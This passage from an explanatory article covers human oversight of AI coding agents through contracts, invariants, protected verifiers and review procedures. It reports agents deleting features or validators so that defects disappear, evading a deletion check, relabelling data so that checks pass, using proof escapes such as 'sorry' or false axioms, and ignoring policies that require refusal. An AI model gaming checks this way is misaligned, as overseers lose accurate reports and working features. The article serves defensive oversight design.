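Annotations help because checking a given argument is easier than finding one. Murali and colleagues designed their annotations so that a solver can always decide whether the annotated program passes, given enough time and memory. A failure therefore means that the program or an annotation is wrong, not that the solver couldn't reach an answer. Without the annotations, the problem is typically undecidable, and even with them it can be undecidable if, for example, the program multiplies integers. Murali and colleagues verified operations on lists, several kinds of search tree, and a combined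 list and tree based on one in Linux.

### What local checks cost

Local checks restrict how programmers can write code. With ranked locks, a thread that holds a high-ranked lock and needs a lower one must release the first and start again. Taking two locks in the wrong order during startup, before any other thread exists, can't cause a deadlock, but the check rejects it anyway. A type checker may likewise reject a function that returns a number in one case and text in another, even if every caller handles both correctly.

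Annotations such as layer numbers, budgets and labels also have to change when the design does, and one change can spread to many modules. Agents can do much of this work, since a wrong annotation normally makes the check fail. This is safe only where the annotation is evidence for a fixed rule. If an agent relabels a password as public, it changes the rule itself, and later checks will pass even if the code leaks the password.

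Exceptions also accumulate. The guarantee depends on human review wherever an approved function releases secret data or a block of code bypasses the type checker. A team can closely examine five such places whenever they change, but with five hundred, reviewers are likely to approve many changes without much thought. The local checks on the rest of the program then guarantee less than they appear to.

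## How an overseer can check each change

A review procedure should leave to people only the decisions that a tool can't make, so that reviewers can focus on the changes that need their attention. If a program has contracts, frame conditions and written invariants, a tool can identify those decisions from what each change touches.

### Sorting a change by what it touches

The procedure has five steps:

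1. A tool applies the agent's change to a fresh copy of the program, on a machine that the agent can't access.
2. The tool compares the new contracts, frame conditions and invariants with the old ones and puts the change in one of the categories below. It ignores the agent's own description of the change, which may be wrong.
3. It runs the checks for that category.
4. If a check fails, the change goes back to the agent, with an example of the failure if the tool can find one.
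5. If every check passes, the tool either accepts the change or shows a person the lines that need a decision.

| What the change affects | What the tool checks | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a function's body | the body, against its contract and the module's invariants | the tool |
| A contract, and the new one refines the old | the refinement and the body | the tool |
| A frame condition that now covers more data | the body, the callers and every invariant that reads the added data | the tool if the data is in the same module, otherwise a person |
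| A guarantee that is now weaker | the body and the callers | the tool, unless people set the guarantee or outside programs rely on it |
| An invariant | every function that can break it, and whether the new version implies the old | a person |

A change that fits several rows gets the strictest treatment. A new function has no old contract, so the tool compares it with a function that may modify nothing, and everything it writes counts as an addition to its frame. Changes that fit no row, such as upgrading a library or reorganising a database, go to a person.

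A person should review any change that gives a function access to another module's data, even if every proof succeeds, because the function might break a rule that nobody wrote down. The reviewer may have to read only one line of a frame condition.

The tool accepts a change only if the written contracts and invariants still hold. Someone still has to decide whether the feature is worth having and runs fast enough. It's unclear how much work the procedure would save, because no study described here measured what share of real changes falls into each row.

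### The fee function under review

Suppose the company now keeps the balances and the cached total in one module, with the invariant in a file that agents can't edit. An agent submits the original `charge_fee`. The function is new and writes to a balance, which the invariant reads, so the tool tries to prove the invariant and fails. Before any person has to look at the function, the tool sends it back with a counterexample in which the balances no longer match the total.

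The agent adds the line that lowers the total. Every proof now succeeds and all the data is in one module, so the tool can accept the function.

Later edits could lead to different outcomes:

- If an agent raises the fee to 6, the new postcondition doesn't imply the old one. The tool rechecks the callers. If the contract of `month_end` guarantees a charge of 5, its proof fails, and someone has to decide which number is right.
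- If an agent makes the function change customers' email preferences as well, the ledger's proofs still succeed. But the preferences belong to another module, so a person sees the addition and can ask why a fee needs it.
- If an agent proposes changing = to ≤ in the invariant, the tool finds that the new rule is weaker and asks a person to decide.

### What the agent must not be able to change

None of this means much if the agent can edit the checks. These have to be out of its reach:

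- the invariants, and any contracts that people have approved
- the verifier, its settings and the list of files it checks
- the tests that count towards acceptance
- the script that runs the checks and accepts the change

The agent can safely write proofs, loop annotations and the contracts of internal functions, because a mistake in these normally makes a proof fail. It also needs a way to propose changes to protected rules, since they may be wrong.

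Proof languages also let programmers skip proofs. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Dafny and Verus let a programmer assume a fact anywhere in the code. These features are useful for unfinished work, but one false assumption can make every theorem provable. The tool should reject new assumptions unless a person approves them. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, which is more reliable than searching the text for them.

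*A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes checks of this kind for a small program that lets computers take turns using a shared resource. The checks confirm that the Lean code contains no `sorry` and no new axioms. They also insert a false condition into the proof and confirm that the proof then fails. If it still passed, that would reveal a set-up that accepts anything.

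An agent can also introduce a contradiction through a definition. Theorem's example is a program that takes the real numbers and their properties as axioms. If an agent could define the real numbers as an empty set and keep the axiom that they aren't empty, it could prove anything from the contradiction. Theorem's checker therefore also examines how an agent fills in definitions that the original left open.

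### Removing the feature to remove the fault

Even when the invariant is protected, the agent can still satisfy it easily by deleting `charge_fee`. The balances then add up, but the company collects no fee. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often agents do this.

Wynter prepared 30 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review), each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Twenty-five contained a total of 31 planted defects, and the other five were correct. Most of the defects broke project rules that aren't evident from the code, such as which layers may import which others, or that a new command must come with a test.

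Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times under each set-up. In the first set-up, the agent had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems on its own. In the second, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. These findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but not the code. If problems remained after the first attempt, the agent could try once more. CodeAssure also reported when the agent had deleted a file that the pull request added, and Wynter ran a third set-up with this deletion check turned off.

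A run counted as repaired only if all its defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. Each number in the table is out of 125 runs.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed alone | Feature removed with findings, deletion check off | Feature removed with findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 32 (26%) | 86 (69%) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
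| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 57 (46%) | 113 (90%) | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 56 (45%) | 116 (93%) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Working alone, the largest model did no better than the medium one, and it removed the feature more often than either of the other models. It would have scored 80% if the only test were whether the defect was gone. When the defect was visible in the code, as when a function had been renamed but its callers still used the old name, all three models nearly always succeeded alone. This fits the earlier experiments on missing facts, in which a model's size mattered less than whether it had the fact.

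The deletion check raised the repair rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Fable's 8-point increase could be due to chance. The check looked only for deleted or emptied files, and agents got around it by deleting code within a file. In two Python pull requests, a validator (code that checks incoming data) depended on a forbidden import, and 21 apparent repairs across all the set-ups obeyed the import rule by deleting the validator and keeping its file.

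Incomplete findings can also mislead an agent. One pull request broke four calls to a function, but CodeAssure reported only one. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired the defect every time when working alone.

Several features of the study call for caution about the size of the effect. Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure. The checker already had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. The agents had different instructions in the two set-ups, and only those with findings could make a second attempt. They had no compiler, and nobody ran the projects' tests on the repairs. The study is good evidence that telling an agent which rule it broke and where helps a great deal, but it doesn't show that CodeAssure would find violations of rules nobody had given it.

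For the ledger, the overseer needs the invariant and also a protected requirement that the feature exists. The agent's original test could serve as that requirement, because it would fail if `charge_fee` were deleted or empty.

### PDD Kit

*PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype for proof-driven development (PDD) that divides review in a similar way. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, built it with Microsoft Research and first published it that November.

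PDD Kit works inside a shared planning document. It reads the existing code and prompts the team with questions a careful reviewer would ask. It records the answers in an intent artifact as plain statements, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." After two reviewers approve the artifact, PDD Kit turns the parts it can formalise into a Verus specification, and Verus checks the agent's code against it. If the specification contradicts itself, PDD Kit returns the question to the team to decide.

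The proof doesn't cover some requirements, such as the behaviour of a cryptography library that another company wrote. PDD Kit tests these instead. Each result has a label showing whether it was proved or tested. An overseer needs this label because a tested requirement would look proved if both got the same green tick.

GitHub Next calls it "vibe verification" when a model proves a weak specification that it wrote itself. The two approvals are meant to prevent this, but they help only if the reviewers notice what is missing. Two people who have never heard of the cached total would approve an intent artifact that leaves it out. The tool's questions might bring up the total if the tool reads `report`, but it has the same context limits as any other agent.

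There is very little evidence that PDD Kit works in practice. Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026) summarises a trial that Microsoft Research described. The team verified the login logic of Pet Store, a demonstration shop written in Rust, and found existing bugs. The developer read the intent but not the generated code line by line. AI agents wrote this summary, and no person read it before publication. It doesn't give the number of bugs found, the time taken, or a comparison with ordinary review of the same code.

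### One specification for many tasks

With PDD Kit, people have to approve the intent behind every feature. For some kinds of work, Theorem wants to avoid this by having people review a specification generator once. The generator then writes a specification for each task.

Theorem tested the idea in lf-lean, a project to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq into Lean. For each statement, the generator derived a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. Agents translated and proved 1,237 statements without help. Six of the other 39 were especially difficult and held up the rest. A person spent about 15 hours on those six, and agents then completed the remaining 33. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years for the whole job.

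Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. The agents worked on one statement at a time, relying on those they had already verified. No model succeeded when it attempted more than nine dependencies at once. This is further evidence that dividing a proof at fixed interfaces helps agents with bounded context.

Theorem claims that human oversight can stay constant however many tasks the agents complete. This is plausible for translation, refactoring and optimisation, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. However, humans have to review the generator very carefully, since one mistake affects every task. For instance, Theorem had to use a stricter definition of equivalence than the simplest one, under which any two true statements are equivalent and "1 = 1" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct".

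A specification derived from old code also preserves the code's bugs, so a faithful translation of the faulty `charge_fee` would still be faulty. And the generator can't help with new behaviour, such as the first fee.

A module invariant fills part of this gap, because it also applies to new functions and people review it only once, as they would a specification generator. But each invariant covers one rule, and larger programs have more rules, so human work would still grow with the program, though probably much more slowly than if people reviewed every edit.

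### Checks short of proof

Most codebases have no formal contracts, and many are in languages without a practical verifier. An overseer can still run weaker checks on every change:

| Check | Example in the ledger | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture rule | only `accounts` may write to the balances and the total | a wrong amount inside `accounts` |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | a function that changes a balance must also change the total | a wrong amount |
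| Property-based test | the total matches after every step of random sequences of transfers and fees | functions that the test never calls, and rare inputs |
| Run-time assertion | the total matches whenever a function returns | errors that haven't happened yet |

The static rule in the second row would also reject `transfer`, even though it correctly leaves the total unchanged. A property-based test would accept it. The checks complement one another, and the architecture rule makes the others easier by limiting where the relevant code can be.

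Off-the-shelf tools don't contain a project's own rules. Wynter ran nine free static-analysis tools with their standard settings, and together they found 8 of the 31 planted defects. Six of these came from the Rust build, partly because three forbidden imports created circular dependencies that Rust doesn't allow. Several of the tools accept custom rules, so a team could probably catch many of the other defects by writing its rules in a form the tools can use.

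*FlowCheck* (Wu, 2026) lets people without programming knowledge write such rules. They use an application's own screens to show where information should go, and FlowCheck translates this into a static analysis. In four web applications that Claude Code had written, it caught all 30 violations that Wu planted and raised no false alarms. Three language models searching the same code for bugs were less accurate. Every planted violation broke a rule that already existed, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would think of the right rules.

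When a change isn't supposed to alter behaviour, *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends running the old and new versions on the same random inputs and comparing the results. This tests whether the two versions are equivalent without proving it, and it needs no specification.

### What written rules for agents can do

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, a file that many harnesses load at the start of every session. This makes the agent more likely to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee it.

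Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such files with the changes agents made in real projects. They used a language model to write scripts that test whether a change follows an instruction, and could check 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to. The median was higher, at 100%, because agents followed many instructions every time and others never.

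These numbers are rough. The researchers inspected 94 of the scripts and found that only 67 tested the instruction correctly. A common mistake was to treat an example in the file as the rule itself. Many instructions also can't be checked from the finished code, which doesn't show, for example, whether the agent ran the linter.

Prohibitions seem to be the hardest rules to enforce this way. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with policies about AI contributions. The agents sometimes obeyed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had written the code. By default, they never obeyed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it to a person. This was partly because they rarely read the policies, opening the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. But even when the prompt quoted the prohibition, three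 agents never refused, and the fourth refused only 10% of the time.

AGENTS.md files often have defects of their own. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) checked 100 popular projects for six common defects and flagged at least one in 91 files.

| Defect | Files flagged | Confirmed by a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats rules that automatic tools already enforce | 62 | 58 |
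| Is at least 200 lines long | 42 | not needed |
| Includes instructions for rare tasks | 35 | 29 |
| Contains contradictory instructions | 28 | 16 |
| Has never changed since its creation | 24 | not needed |
| Refers to a document without explaining its purpose | 16 | 14 |

The study didn't test whether these defects make agents perform worse. Length may matter less than the researchers suggest, since McMillan found that it had no detectable effect on compliance with one simple rule in files of up to 500 lines. Contradictions and outdated rules are more worrying. One project's file told agents to put components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, in `packages/components`. Agents tend to follow a written standard even when it is out of date, so an unmaintained file can cause errors they wouldn't otherwise make.

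A team should therefore turn an important instruction into a check wherever it can. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that generates checks from an instruction file and can run them on each change. Voria and colleagues found that more than a quarter of their generated scripts were wrong, so a person should review such checks before relying on them. The written instruction is still worth keeping because it may save the agent a failed attempt.

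### Whether ordinary software has anything to prove

Many programmers doubt that any of this applies to their work. They argue that formal verification makes sense when the code is much more complicated than its specification, as in cryptography or compilers. *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) gives the example of code that stores a set of numbers as individual bits, where the specification is simply that it behaves like an ordinary set. By contrast, an online shop mostly saves and displays records, and a full specification would repeat the code in another language.

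A specification for a single function often repeats the code. "The balance is 5 lower" adds little to `balances[name] -= 5`, and a programmer who gets one wrong may well get the other wrong too. But a global invariant, such as the one-line rule that the balances add up to the total, constrains every function that changes a balance, including functions that nobody has written yet. Ordinary applications have similar rules, such as that customers may see only their own orders and that refunds may not exceed what the customer paid.

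A harder form of the objection is that business rules have exceptions. "Stock must never be negative" fails when the company takes orders for goods it doesn't have yet, and "Refunds may not exceed the payment" fails when the shop compensates a customer for a late delivery. A team that writes hundreds of such rules will spend its time revising them, and its overseers will get used to approving the revisions. It seems better to start with a few rules whose violation would do serious harm and be hard to notice, such as those about money, access and data loss.

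Attempts to build everyday software this way have had mixed results. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes writing a complete blogging site in a language designed for proofs. It concludes that such an application can be "partly" correct by construction. Most of the work was ordinary engineering, and the programmer proved only a few properties. Microsoft's *DeepTest* (2026) has inferred specifications for dozens of projects and used them to find dozens of bugs. Many kinds of software therefore have properties worth checking, though DeepTest checks them with tests, not proofs.

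Proving small components correct now takes much less work than it used to. Brooker estimates that the program for sharing a resource took three hours of human time and a day of agent time. He didn't read any of the implementation, but expects it to have fewer bugs than anything else he has written in 30 years. The checks included proofs about the actual code, an exhaustive search of 10,198,126 states in a small version of the system, and simulated failures. Most teams would probably need more than three hours, since Brooker is an experienced engineer who knew which properties to ask for. He works for Amazon, which sells the agent he used, but even he wouldn't hold most business logic to this standard.

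An ordinary team can use the sorting procedure without proofs. It can put its few invariants in a protected file, require a person to approve changes to that file, and run property-based tests whenever an edit touches data involved in an invariant. Setting this up for a Python ledger might take an afternoon. If the tool accepts an edit, that would mean only that the tests found no violation, and the team should label the result that way. If a violation would be serious enough, the team could move the balances and the total into a small module in a language with a verifier and prove the invariant there.
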